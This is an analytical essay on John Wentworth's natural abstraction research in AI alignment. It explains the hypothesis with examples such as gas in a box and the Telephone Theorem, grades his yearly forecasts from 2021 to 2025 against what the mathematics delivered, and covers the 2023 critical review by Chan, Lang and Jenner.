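# Natural abstraction research: what its researchers forecast and what was achieved

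## What natural abstraction research is trying to deliver

Natural abstraction research is a small branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. People divide the world into concepts such as trees, cars and temperatures, though in principle they could have divided it in endless other ways. Researchers study whether a very different mind, such as an AI, would end up with the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds trained or evolved in the same environment come to use roughly the same high-level concepts.

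John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is the best-known proponent of the hypothesis. Near the end of every year since 2021, he has published a plan or progress update, in later years as part of a joint programme with David Lorell. The plans contain probabilities, durations and expected results, so readers can check them against what happened.

### A gas in a box

Wentworth's usual example is a gas, which he explains in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Molecules bounce around in a closed box, and an observer has measured each one's position and velocity almost perfectly. Each time two molecules collide, the small error in their velocities grows. Suppose it grows tenfold with each collision. After twenty collisions, an error in the twentieth decimal place is as big as the velocity itself, and the original measurement is useless.

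Collisions pass energy from one molecule to another but leave the total unchanged, and the number of molecules and the volume of the box also stay the same. After a short time, those three numbers are the only information that still helps to predict the gas. The observer's best forecast is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, a standard formula for how molecular velocities spread out at a given temperature. The observer can't use it to work out where any particular molecule has gone.

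A human, an alien and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would all rely on the same three numbers. The exception, which Wentworth discusses in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), is a mind that knows the starting conditions precisely enough and has enough computing power to simulate the entire history. No observer of a real gas can do this.

Roughly, a system abstracts well if a short summary holds everything about it that matters far away. For a gear in a gearbox, the summary is one number, the angle of rotation. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth said that six numbers give the position and orientation of a water bottle, although it contains something like 10^23 particles.

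Gases are an easy case, though, because their conserved quantities are known from physics, and no conservation law is known for everyday concepts such as "apple". For these concepts, Wentworth argues in the interview from how babies learn words. A baby picks up "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a rule for using the word has to classify each one as apple or not-apple, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A labelled example eliminates at most half of the remaining rules, so a learner with no prior leanings would need around 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore start with strong leanings about what a word could mean, and Wentworth proposes that natural abstractions explain these leanings.

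The arithmetic shows that the leanings exist, but it is much weaker evidence of where they come from. A baby and its parents have nearly the same kind of brain, so a quirk of human brains would explain the fast learning just as well, and an AI might lack that quirk.

Readers raised versions of this worry in 2021, in the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the post in which Wentworth announced his project. One distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis (short summaries work) from a "unique" one (there is a single natural set of abstractions), and pointed out that cultures and academic fields arrive at different abstractions despite having the same brains. Another thought "trees" was a much better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts. A third gave the example of Polynesian navigators, who track a reference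 island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the island for an emergency port.

Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People on an equatorial island may never need the concept of snow. But no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to snow, so two minds that both have the concept can't be using subtly different versions of it. This is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the claim. On this view, minds draw their concepts from the same set, but an AI may lack a concept that its designers need.

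### What shared concepts would do for alignment

People generally care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. But an engineer who wants an AI to protect a forest has no way to define "tree" in terms of particles, and no reliable way to find whatever represents trees inside a neural network. The network consists of a huge number of numerical settings tuned on data, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They have to decide what to treat as the unit of meaning, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of the network's activity, and the units they pick often respond to several unrelated things at once. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that researchers are choosing the units when they should be discovering them. A theory of natural abstraction is supposed to tell them which units to look for and what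 each one corresponds to in the world.

Wentworth proposed retargeting the search in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers would find an AI's internal concept of a desired goal and the internal process it uses to search for ways to reach goals, then rewire that process to aim at that concept. This works only if the AI has both, and people would still have to pick the right goal.

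Natural abstraction research would still leave a large part of the problem unsolved, which is choosing the AI's goal. The research group Dovetail, which also works on abstraction, describes a similar idea in *Convergence of abstractions* and calls it far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence. Wentworth guessed in 2022 that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values". One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on having a human sort of mind. If so, the hypothesis would not cover some of what people value most.

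### The 2021 project and the abstraction thermometer

On 6 April 2021, Wentworth announced the project to test the hypothesis. He broke the hypothesis into three claims and matched each with a type of experiment. Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems have short summaries like the gas's. The test is to run a detailed simulation of something realistic and check how much information reaches its distant parts. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use, so the same simulation should yield things people recognise. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of mind learn the same summaries. The test is to train a system in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known and look for those abstractions inside the system.

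Calculating by brute force which information travels far would mean integrating over an enormous number of noise variables, so the project first needed practical algorithms. It then needed an efficient way to check whether a trained system had learned a particular abstraction, and after that, theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments. Wentworth wrote in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that he wasn't sure what the theorems should be. He planned to repeatedly train systems, model the results and test the model on new cases.

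The research was ultimately meant to produce an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that identifies the abstractions in an environment and returns them in a standard, readable form. The final test of the hypothesis would be to use the tool on the real world and see whether it returns familiar objects.

A reader who later reviewed the post asked what would count as success or failure. If the tool returned trees and benches when pointed at a park, that would be striking evidence for the hypothesis. If it returned noise, the hypothesis might be false or the tool might be broken. The simulated worlds with known abstractions are the obvious place to calibrate the tool, but Wentworth did not say in the post what result would make him give up the hypothesis.

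By 2023 he was calling the tool a "pragmascope" and had outlined how to build it. The steps were to train a neural network on the environment, find the internal structures that correspond to natural abstractions, and translate them into something a person can read. The middle step relied on what he called a "grand theorem", which nobody had proved. It would show that certain structures in any trained or evolved system tend to correspond to the abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers can work towards it from the physical side, as with the gas, or from the network side, by training several designs on real-world data and looking for what they have in common. Wentworth wrote in 2025 that the physical side had been the main focus for years and that he and Lorell understood the network side less well.

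The work had modest resources. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, listed a $35,000 grant for it in *May 2021* (2021), and Wentworth committed to working on it for at least six months. About six months later, he re-evaluated the work in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (2021).

The field has stayed small. In the *Natural abstractions* entry of the Shallow Review, Arb Research, which surveys technical AI safety every year, estimated that the work occupied one to ten full-time equivalents and named Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. It estimated over 500 for "iterative alignment", the adjustment of existing models by training on their outputs. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so neither figure is precise, but the gap is far too big for that to explain. In a group this small, a result can arrive late simply because one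 person has moved on to another problem.

### Planning in a field without a paradigm

A paradigm is a shared set of questions, tools and standards. Wentworth's example of a field with one is satellite launches, where engineers know the subproblems and which approximations hold, and can expect both to carry over to the next satellite. He contrasts this with solid-state electronics in 1940, when the existing theories didn't work, the first concrete attempts had failed, and it wasn't obvious which assumption was to blame. In *The Plan* (2021), the first of the yearly plans, he wrote that alignment was at the same pre-paradigmatic stage.

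Work in such a field is often deconfusion, which means looking for the right questions and concepts before trying to answer a well-posed question. In the 2023 plan, Wentworth quotes a fictional dialogue that illustrates this. One character wants to reach the Moon by aiming a spaceplane at it and letting the pilot adjust. The other replies that nobody yet understands what a path to the Moon looks like, and that the job for now is to become less confused about trajectories. Wentworth's own questions are of this type, such as whether an E. coli bacterium has a model of the world and, if so, what that model is.

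Even if deconfusion produces a theorem, researchers still have to cross the theory-practice gap by turning that result into a method that works on real systems such as neural networks. Wentworth's example is the transistor. Getting the first field-effect transistor to work was hard, but after that, engineers could devise other solid-state components without much new theory. In 2021, he expected crossing this gap to be most of the work of understanding.

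To choose a problem under these conditions, Wentworth looks for robust bottlenecks, subproblems that block many different plans. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. That person can't know the route, but fast prototyping and good ways to see electric fields inside a material would help on nearly any route. He regards abstraction as a similar bottleneck for alignment. In 2022 he decided that corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to accept correction) was probably a better target than human values, and he changed his plan but continued his research on abstraction.

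This is sensible risk management, but it makes the programme harder to evaluate. If a step in the plan fails, Wentworth can truthfully say that he was never trying to make that particular plan happen. A fair assessment has to consider separately whether events followed the plan and whether the work on the bottleneck proved useful.

An inside view is a forecast built from the details of one's own project, and an outside view is a forecast built from how similar projects turned out. A researcher takes the inside view if she adds up the steps left in a proof and gets three months, and the outside view if she forecasts a year because the last four proofs each took that long. In the 2021 plan, Wentworth expected that putting together a usable alignment method in a hurry would take under 12 months. He raised the estimate to 18–24 months to allow for iteration, safety margins and the planning fallacy,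 which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. That is a step towards the outside view, though he didn't cite any comparable projects.

### Why outsiders can check the programme

Most research is hard to check against its forecasts, because papers report what worked and the earlier expectations mostly stay in private proposals or researchers' heads. Unlike most research groups, Wentworth has published dated expectations and reported on them yearly, under his own name, since 2021. He says in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* that he treats a plan as a prediction of how things will probably go, so it is fair to grade his plans as forecasts.

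The yearly plans aren't enough to judge the forecasts by, because the same person makes the forecasts and writes the progress reports. Proofs are the firmest outside check. Anyone competent can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, including the theorems about natural latents, the mathematical objects at the centre of the recent work, but a valid proof doesn't show that real neural networks satisfy those assumptions. Experiments and prototypes can show that, and they are the only direct evidence of whether anyone has crossed the gap between theory and practice. Wider developments in alignment research and AI help test the forecasts about the field, such as when it would acquire a paradigm and how much time was left before very capable AI, but they are weak evidence of who deserves the credit. Records of forecasts in other kinds of research are needed to judge whether a result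 that comes three years late, or never comes, is unusual.

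## What the yearly plans forecast, 2021 to 2025

Wentworth's yearly plans mix forecasts, hopes and conditional claims, often within a few lines of each other, and grading them all the same way would be unfair. He made a forecast when he gave a 40% chance that alignment researchers would converge on one problem within two years. When he writes that he hopes for a certain theorem, he doesn't say how likely he thinks it is. A conditional claim, such as how long AGI will take if the excitement about current models is overblown, can be graded only if the condition holds. He also kept a few estimates private and published them a year later, when he already knew how the first year had gone.

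### The 2021 plan

In *The Plan*, from December 2021, Wentworth gave his approach a better than 50% chance of working before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His median date for AGI, which he called a gut estimate, was 10 to 15 years away, between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036. He thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by the median date, so no single arrival date can prove the estimate wrong, though an arrival in 2024 or 2060 would count heavily against it.

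His optimism depended on another forecast, that work on alignment would go through a phase transition in about five years, from its pre-paradigmatic state to one with a general roadmap and toolset. The five years end in December 2026. He based the estimate on eyeballing the rate of progress and on his sense of how close the right concepts were.

He also hedged the forecast. He expected, at the very least, to have a workable paradigm himself, but was less sure whether anyone else would adopt it. Outsiders can see whether a field shares a set of tools, but if only one researcher uses a paradigm, they mostly have to take his word that it works.

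Wentworth thought the transition might happen through either the abstraction thermometer or a handful of selection theorems, which are results about the structures that training or evolution tends to produce. Training and evolution both tend to find solutions that are broad, meaning that many nearby settings work about as well, and robust, meaning that small changes in the environment don't break them. There are informal arguments that such solutions will be modular and will pursue goals, but he thought nobody had good formal versions. After abstraction, he expected to work out why trained and evolved systems are so modular, and he then expected selection theorems to get him most of the way to his goal. He gave no dates.

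The earliest date in the plan was the first half of 2022, when he would have efficient, "demo-ready" algorithms for extracting abstractions. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability while he did other things. He wrote "expect/hope", so this is somewhere between a forecast and a wish. Elsewhere in the plan he wrote that if he found out AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months making the algorithms efficient and then concentrate on applying them, which suggests he thought they were nearly finished.

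In the plan, Wentworth explained that he expected to go much faster than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work on the theory of agency had been slow, because he thought MIRI had been asking slightly wrong questions. Its researchers wanted to design an AI with guaranteed properties, while he wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria and markets. For example, to study agents that copy themselves, MIRI asked what one proof system can prove about its successor. Wentworth would treat the same problem as a baseline model of evolution, because researchers can compare such a model with how real organisms evolve.

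His forecast relied on a typical inside-view argument, because he explained why MIRI, the closest comparison available, didn't apply to him. He may well have been right about the method, though.

### The 2022 update and the private estimate

On 1 December 2022, in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that a year earlier he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years. He had allowed about three years for the core concepts of agent foundations (the general theory of goal-directed systems) and five for crossing the theory-practice gap. On that schedule, counted from December 2021, the concepts would be finished at the end of 2024 and the whole plan at the end of 2029. The 2024 date is less firm because he expected the two kinds of work to overlap.

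These are the most useful numbers in the series, because this is the only place where he split the programme into stages and said how long each would take. But he first published them alongside his judgement that the first year had gone in line with the estimate, or slightly better, so readers had not seen the prediction before he graded it.

The disclosure explains his public odds of "better than 50%", which were his outside view after allowing for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises. Eight years from 2021 is two to seven years before his median date for AGI, so he had already discounted his own schedule quite a lot.

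In his main new forecast, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks as its main work within one to two years (by December 2023 or December 2024). He thought this would settle into a paradigm in which interpretability researchers ran the experiments and theorists worked out what kinds of structure the networks' internals represent. As that happened, he expected more proposals for reading and writing a network's internals directly and less interest in convoluted training schemes.

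Wentworth's evidence was that by early 2022, he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at roughly the same problem from different directions. Interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it experimentally. Outsiders had very little evidence of Garrabrant's work on the problem. One reader didn't recognise it in his recent posts and asked which work Wentworth meant. Wentworth replied that Garrabrant hadn't published much on it yet, and pointed to a comment thread and some conversations in person.

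He gave the convergence a 40% chance, so he thought it would probably not happen on that schedule. If it didn't, his forecast would look slightly better, and the field would still have until December 2026 to acquire a paradigm. He didn't say what share of researchers would have to work on something for it to count as the field's main work. A count of researchers or papers could settle whether the field had converged, but only if someone chose the cut-off in advance.

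Another reader asked whether people had the 9 to 14 years left in his original AGI estimate. Wentworth answered with a passage he had drafted for the update and then cut. He gave a 20–30% chance of AGI in about five years, around the end of 2027. He thought deep learning needed about one more advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern chatbots, to reach human-level AI. The transformer had come about five years after the previous big advance, and another five years had passed since, so on that naive pattern the next one was due. If one or two more years went by without it, he would shift quite a bit towards longer timelines.

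He had further reasons to expect the next advance to be harder than the last, but he kept them to himself because a list of the remaining technical problems might help somebody solve them. That choice is defensible, but it means nobody else can check an important part of his reasoning.

### From human values to whatever an AI can express

The goal of the 2021 plan was ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth chose it because it was the best possible outcome. The main easier alternative he took seriously was to simulate people working on alignment for a very long time and use their answer. He left this to others, mainly because he doubted machine learning could imitate people accurately enough before AI became dangerous.

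A year later, value learning was still his long-term target, but he no longer assumed it should come first. He now wanted researchers to find out which goals an AI's internal concepts can naturally express. His candidates were human values, corrigibility, imitation of humans and "Do What I Mean", where the AI follows the intention behind an instruction.

The change had started with corrigibility. Wentworth used to see it as a loose collection of desirable behaviours, and MIRI's attempts to formalise it had clashed with expected utility maximisation, the standard theory of rational choice. He had also assumed that an AI with the right values would accept correction anyway, because people want it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued to him in conversation that if people value corrigibility, expressing human values mathematically requires expressing corrigibility too, so aiming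 at values doesn't avoid the problem of formalising it.

Wentworth also found an older argument of Yudkowsky's that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI that builds another AI and knows that it makes mistakes would want its creation to behave in certain ways when those mistakes show up, and those ways might be the same for humans, aliens and AIs. One reader of the update thought this was circular, because AIs would use corrigibility when building other AIs only if it were a natural concept, and the example gives no reason to think that it is. Wentworth himself now thought only that corrigibility might be a coherent concept, and he didn't commit to it in the update.

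By the end of 2023, full corrigibility was on his list of problems to tackle after the main theorem, though he thought others could start on part of it. His plan was now to look through an AI's concepts for "a good alignment target", a phrase he used again in 2025.

The later plans are more flexible than the 2021 plan, but their failure is harder to recognise. The 2021 plan would have failed if an AI had learned the wrong values. Under the later plans, if no AI has a usable concept of human values, researchers can try the next candidate target. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that he was slightly more optimistic than before, but he gave no separate odds for the new goal.

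A reader raised a further objection, which applies to any target. An AI might learn the concept "tree" and still disagree with people about whether a palm counts as one, and safety might depend on such cases. Wentworth replied that a natural abstraction is a cluster of similar things, described by something like its average and spread, with no sharp boundary. The reader answered that an AI has to draw the line somewhere when it acts, and that slightly different training data could move the line. If so, finding the target among an AI's concepts is only part of the job, and Wentworth has not forecast how long the rest would take.

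### The 2023 plan and the grand theorem

*The Plan − 2023 Version* contains Wentworth's fullest account of what understanding abstraction should produce. He wanted the grand theorem to cover human brains as well as neural networks. If structures in both correspond at least approximately to the same parts of the world, researchers can translate between a network's concepts and their own.

Wentworth set a high standard for the definitions in such a theory. His example is a device that might leak secrets by radio. If engineers ensure only that the radio signal has zero correlation with the secrets, a clever adversary can still recover something from more complicated statistical patterns. If they ensure zero mutual information, a measure that covers every kind of statistical dependence, the adversary learns nothing. Wentworth wants definitions of concepts that hold up as well as mutual information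 does. He accepts approximations, as long as they don't break down completely in some new situation. A tool that finds trees inside one image model but returns nonsense on the next would not meet this standard.

He hoped for this in the "medium term" but didn't say how long that was. A proof would be easy to check, but the theorem has no draft statement yet. He wrote that certain kinds of structures would tend to sync up "in some way" with natural abstractions, so mathematicians could prove something weak that fits those words but doesn't help anyone read a neural network.

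By 2023, Wentworth had also revised the 2021 roadmap, in which he had expected selection theorems to provide most of what he needed. He now thought that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of a learning problem affects what a network learns, was probably the right picture, and that the people already working on it were headed in the right direction. This left part of the work to other researchers, who had not agreed to his schedule.

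The post's only success probability was an older estimate of roughly 10% for "alignment by default". This is the idea that neural networks will learn human-like concepts anyway, so ordinary training with human feedback might be enough to make them pursue what people want. Wentworth expected the shared concepts part to "basically work", but he thought the feedback was a problem. Human raters make systematic mistakes, and an AI that perfectly learns what they reward also learns those mistakes. The 10% is therefore mostly a judgement about training methods and a poor guide to how his own research would go.

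Wentworth and Lorell were also experimenting with the image generator Stable Diffusion. If they succeeded, they would probably turn the work into a simple product to get feedback from the market. In the comments, Wentworth wrote that if the work went unexpectedly well, they would release a tool that controls an image generator or language model by changing its internals. It would work far better than prompting, and the major AI companies would scramble to catch up and offer to buy them out. If they published the methods, others would widely adopt them within weeks. He called the example overly specific, but it is the clearest description of practical success in any of the plans, because anyone could compare such a tool with ordinary prompting. The forecast has no date, however, and applies only if the research succeeds.

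Wentworth didn't return to the 40% forecast in the post. A reader asked in the comments how the convergence was going.

### Lower odds in 2024 and no odds in 2025

At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up on the field becoming paradigmatic soon, and that he had therefore lowered his main forecast, the probability of a good outcome. He had no firm number, but said it was "definitely below 50%".

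Wentworth and Lorell had also estimated that they needed to become roughly three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He didn't say how to measure productivity or which deadline they needed to meet.

If researchers need to work three to four times faster to finish in the time they have, the work would take three to four times that long at their current speed. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* took the estimate to assume AGI in about ten years, which would mean that roughly 30 to 40 years of work remained at the 2024 pace. In 2022, Wentworth's inside view had been seven more years. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, and the word "feel" makes the later one vague, but the change seems too large to be a small correction.

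Wentworth now had two AGI timelines, depending on whether models like OpenAI's recent o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, would reach criticality. By this he meant the ability to improve themselves autonomously in more than a narrow way. If they would, criticality was probably two to three years off, at the end of 2026 or 2027. His median guess was that they wouldn't, though he wasn't very confident. In that case, he thought AGI still required about one more advance as big as the transformer and about ten years seemed reasonable, which puts it around the end of 2034. He also thought an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, would be likely in that case within "the next year or so".

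The slower case falls inside the window he gave in 2021, and the faster one falls well before it. He gave no probabilities for the two cases, so readers can't combine them into a new median.

In the 2025 update, neither Wentworth nor Lorell gives a probability or a date. They think they can probably make a little more progress with natural latents, their main mathematical result so far, but they don't know what the next result to build on will look like. A reader asked how Wentworth's AGI timeline had changed and suggested a middle case of about five years, but neither researcher gave a new figure.

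The researchers listed several open problems. They want to know why boxes joined by lines work for so many kinds of technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, and whether they can prove that this format always works. They want general rules for the laws that high-level quantities obey, such as the gas laws, and an efficient way to derive those laws from low-level details. They would also like to generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary. For neural networks, the central problem is how a network represents the structure of its environment, and ideally they would solve it without knowing that structure beforehand. The problems are concrete enough that an outsider could tell if one were solved, but as a forecast the list covers only what the researchers would work on.

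### Dates from another researcher

At the end of 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who also works on agent foundations, was fairly optimistic about a robust solution to alignment, with a "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030, and expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. He quotes this forecast in *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025). In September 2025 he was "pretty satisfied" on the inside view, because he had a high-level plan that approached the problem from a new direction.

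Ruthenis aims to build standalone world-models for scenarios where alignment is extremely hard and people get only one try. He deserves credit for quoting his old dates, but he hadn't defined a solid result beforehand, and it is generous to count a plan of attack as one. He also pays readers $5 to $100 for finding flaws in the agenda.

### The forecasts and their due dates

Due dates in the table count from the month when the forecaster made the estimate.

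| Made | Forecast | Type | Due | What would fulfil it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | Better than 50% that the plan works in time | Forecast | When AGI arrives | A working alignment method before AGI |
| Dec 2021 | AGI in 10–15 years (median) | Forecast | Dec 2031 to Dec 2036 | AGI near the window; one arrival date can't settle a median |
| Dec 2021 | Alignment gets a paradigm in about 5 years | Forecast | Dec 2026 | A roadmap and tools that the field shares; in the weaker version, a paradigm that Wentworth finds workable |
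| Dec 2021 | Efficient abstraction algorithms, which engineers then apply | "Expect/hope" | June 2022 for the algorithms; no date for their use | A working demonstration, then use by others in interpretability |
| Dec 2021 | Modularity next, then selection theorems | Forecast of the order of work | None | Results on why trained systems are modular, followed by wider theorems |
| Dec 2021 | Core concepts in about 3 years | Private until Dec 2022 | Dec 2024 | An agreed core theory of agents |
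| Dec 2021 | Theory-practice gap crossed in about 5 further years | Private until Dec 2022 | Dec 2029 | Methods from the theory that work on real systems |
| Dec 2022 | 40% that the field converges on decoding networks' internal language | Forecast | Dec 2023 to Dec 2024 | Most alignment work on this problem |
| Dec 2022 | 20–30% on AGI in about 5 years | Forecast, in a comment | About Dec 2027 | AGI by that date |
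| Dec 2022 | Longer timelines if no transformer-sized advance comes in 1–2 years | Conditional | Dec 2023 to Dec 2024 | No such advance, and a later AGI estimate from Wentworth |
| Dec 2023 | Grand theorem and a tool built on it | Hope | "Medium term" | A proof, and a tool that works across different networks |
| Dec 2023 | A simple product if the image-model work succeeds | Conditional | None | A public tool that controls a model through its internals |
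| End of 2023 | Ruthenis: solid intermediate results, then a robust solution | Forecast, then a deadline | End of 2025, then 2030 | Results that other researchers accept as solid; then a working solution |
| Dec 2024 | Below 50% for a good outcome | Forecast | When AGI arrives | A bad outcome, though one outcome can't settle it |
| Dec 2024 | A 3–4 times productivity gain, needed to feel on track | Condition for success | None | No stated measure |
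| Dec 2024 | Criticality in 2–3 years if reasoning models can get there | Conditional | Dec 2026 to Dec 2027 | AI that improves itself broadly without human help |
| Dec 2024 | Otherwise, AGI in about 10 years | Conditional | About Dec 2034 | AGI near that date |
| Dec 2024 | In the slower case, a likely AI winter "in the next year or so" | Conditional | About the end of 2025 | A collapse in AI funding and interest |

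### How the forecasts became harder to check

Wentworth last gave dates for the natural abstraction programme itself in a private estimate that he disclosed in December 2022. His later dated forecasts are all about AI, so readers can check his views on reasoning models to within a year or two. They have no date by which to expect the grand theorem, a pragmascope or the next foothold.

Wentworth's wording also became softer in later posts. In 2021, he called the five-year transition to a paradigm a "crucial load-bearing part" of his model, but when he gave up on it in 2024, he called it a hope. For the algorithms, he wrote "expect/hope" in 2021. A year later, when he reported that they basically hadn't arrived, he wrote that he had been "hoping" for them, and he described them more narrowly, as algorithms for simulated environments. These changes are small, and there's no sign that he meant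 to mislead anyone, since the older posts are still online and he links to them. But someone who reads only the later posts will think that he committed himself to less than he did.

New readers are quite likely to start with the 2023 version of the plan. Wentworth wrote the 2024 and 2025 updates as follow-ups to it, and in 2024 he told readers that it contained everything they needed to know about the current plan. That was reasonable as a description of the research, but the 2023 version doesn't include the five-year paradigm forecast, the eight-year estimate or the 40% figure.

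The fallback plan also became less specific. In 2021 and again in 2023, Wentworth wrote that he would change strategy when AGI was around 18 to 24 months away. In 2025, he and Lorell planned to stay mostly with foundational work until "very late in the game". An outsider could have compared the earlier rule with Wentworth's own timelines to judge whether it was time to switch, but the 2025 plan gives no threshold to check.

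The lack of an estimate in 2025 may partly reflect honesty. The early dates came from gut feeling, and nobody can seriously predict when they will find a foothold they haven't identified. But Wentworth had an estimate in 2021, when he understood the problem less well. A wide range of dates, with a probability attached, would have given readers something to check without implying much precision.

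## What the mathematics delivered

In December 2021, Wentworth privately expected to have the core concepts of agent foundations by around the end of 2024. By then, he and Lorell had a solid definition of a concept that two minds must share. But they no longer had a result that Wentworth had counted as progress in 2022, and they had yet to develop much of the theory they wanted.

### The Telephone Theorem

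One part of the theory predated the estimate. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treated the physical world as a game of Telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what they think they heard.

Suppose the message is a yes or a no, both equally likely, and every player gets it wrong 10% of the time. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you can learn about one thing from another, and a perfect copy of this message would carry one bit. After one whisper, 0.53 bits remain. After ten, fewer than 0.01 bits remain, so the last player's answer is barely better than a guess.

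Each player hears only the player before, so no whisper can add information about the original message. The mutual information with the original therefore never rises from one step to the next, and because it can't drop below zero, it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each further step loses almost nothing, so the later players in a long chain pass on any surviving information almost perfectly.

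Wentworth then worked out that two neighbouring messages, M1 and M2, hold the same information about the original only if some feature of M1 always equals some feature of M2 (formally, f(M1) = g(M2) with probability 1) and that feature carries everything either message reveals about the original. He calls this equality a deterministic constraint. If the players garble the words but always keep the same number of them, the word count is such a feature. In a sealed box of gas, where the "messages" are snapshots of the molecules at successive moments, the total energy is such a feature.

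The same reasoning works across space. Someone who measures a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen gets the information through many layers of air, each affecting the next much as one player whispers to another. The air is cooler further out, but the observer can correct for that predictable change, so the noise comes from random air currents.

The constraint only has to become exact in the limit, which matters when information exists in many copies. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, and repeats this with each new piece. If a typical cut is off by 1 millimetre, a single string after ten rounds is typically off by about 3 millimetres, and the error keeps growing. But the typical error in the average length of all the strings never exceeds 1 millimetre, so the average preserves the original length fairly well.

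One reader of the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological". The feature certain to satisfy the theorem is the set of odds an observer would give each possible original message after hearing the current one. Those odds must eventually settle, because the messages cannot keep losing information forever. Wentworth wanted features more like temperature or volume. The theorem narrows the search for these but does not identify them, and the reader had no idea how anyone would find them in a general system.

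### The maximum-entropy proof

Someone who has the right summary of a system still needs to know how likely each detailed state is given that summary. A complete table of these probabilities would be too large to write down. For 100 small patches of wood in a chair, each with 10 possible states, it would have 10^100 entries.

Wentworth hoped that these probabilities would usually take a maximum-entropy form. A maximum-entropy distribution matches certain averages and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, for example, fixes only the average energy of the molecules. He wanted the probability of a detailed state x to be proportional to exp(λ · [f1(x) + f2(x) + …]), where each f depends on only a small neighbourhood of the system and λ is a short list of numbers equivalent to the high-level summary. A program would then need only a few numbers and one small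 function for each neighbourhood, instead of the table. This was meant to make abstractions much easier to compute.

*Maxent and Abstractions* (Wentworth, 2022) gave two partial arguments for this form. One extends the Telephone Theorem. Each step in a chain mixes probabilities, which can raise entropy but can't lower it. Mixing leaves only conserved quantities unchanged, so the distribution should drift towards maximum entropy given those quantities. Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy, though it held up when he checked it on small systems. It also covers only information passing along a single line, so it can't show that the summary is a sum over neighbourhoods in space.

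His other argument used the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, his extension of a classical result in statistics. Roughly, if a small summary of the data captures everything relevant about some unknown quantity, the distribution must have a form like the one above, except for a few variables that may not fit. The argument also used a definition of abstraction based on resampling, which repeatedly picks one part of a system, discards its value and draws a new one consistent with the rest. Any information that survives must have been present in more than one part. Wentworth didn't know whether this definition would agree with the Telephone Theorem in realistic, approximate cases.

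In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he reported that he had finally worked out a satisfying proof for Bayes nets, which are networks whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. He planned to write the proof up as a paper and then implement the algorithms that followed from it.

The proof had been public for less than four months when, in March 2023, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) reported that Wentworth now considered it incorrect and gave an 80% chance that the statement itself was false. The proof relied on a claim from his work on resampling that if each variable in a network depends directly on only a few others, this should still be true after taking the surviving information into account. His proof of that claim had also turned out to be wrong. The planned paper therefore lost its main result,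 and the paper he and Lorell published in 2025 covers different mathematics.

When Wentworth graded his first year in the 2022 update, he wrote that theoretical progress had been "considerably faster than expected". The failed proof was the one finished result he described when he summarised his work on natural abstraction, so his feeling that he was on schedule rested partly on a theorem that he soon thought was probably false. He was open with the reviewers about the failure.

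### The 2023 reviews

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the first full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, about a year and a half after Wentworth published his sketches. Some technical conditions for the second theorem remained to be settled. The claims about redundancy, which were meant to connect the different definitions of abstraction, had only rough proofs or intuitive arguments to support them.

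Wentworth had described the core theory of natural abstractions as "80% nailed down". The reviewers weren't convinced, because the theorems didn't address most of the hypothesis. No theorem implied that different minds would learn the same abstractions, or that abstractions are discrete rather than a continuous range of concepts between "tree" and something slightly different. The theorems also didn't show that the summaries are short. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that the summaries were short, while noting that he hadn't yet dealt with their size. In his reply to the review, he agreed that he had been overexcited and that the claim might not be true in general.

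The reviewers next objected that the theorems describe infinite limits. For example, a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise has wiped out any trace of it in another galaxy, and nothing will depend on it by the end of the universe. A theory limited to information that survives forever would exclude nearly every concept people use.

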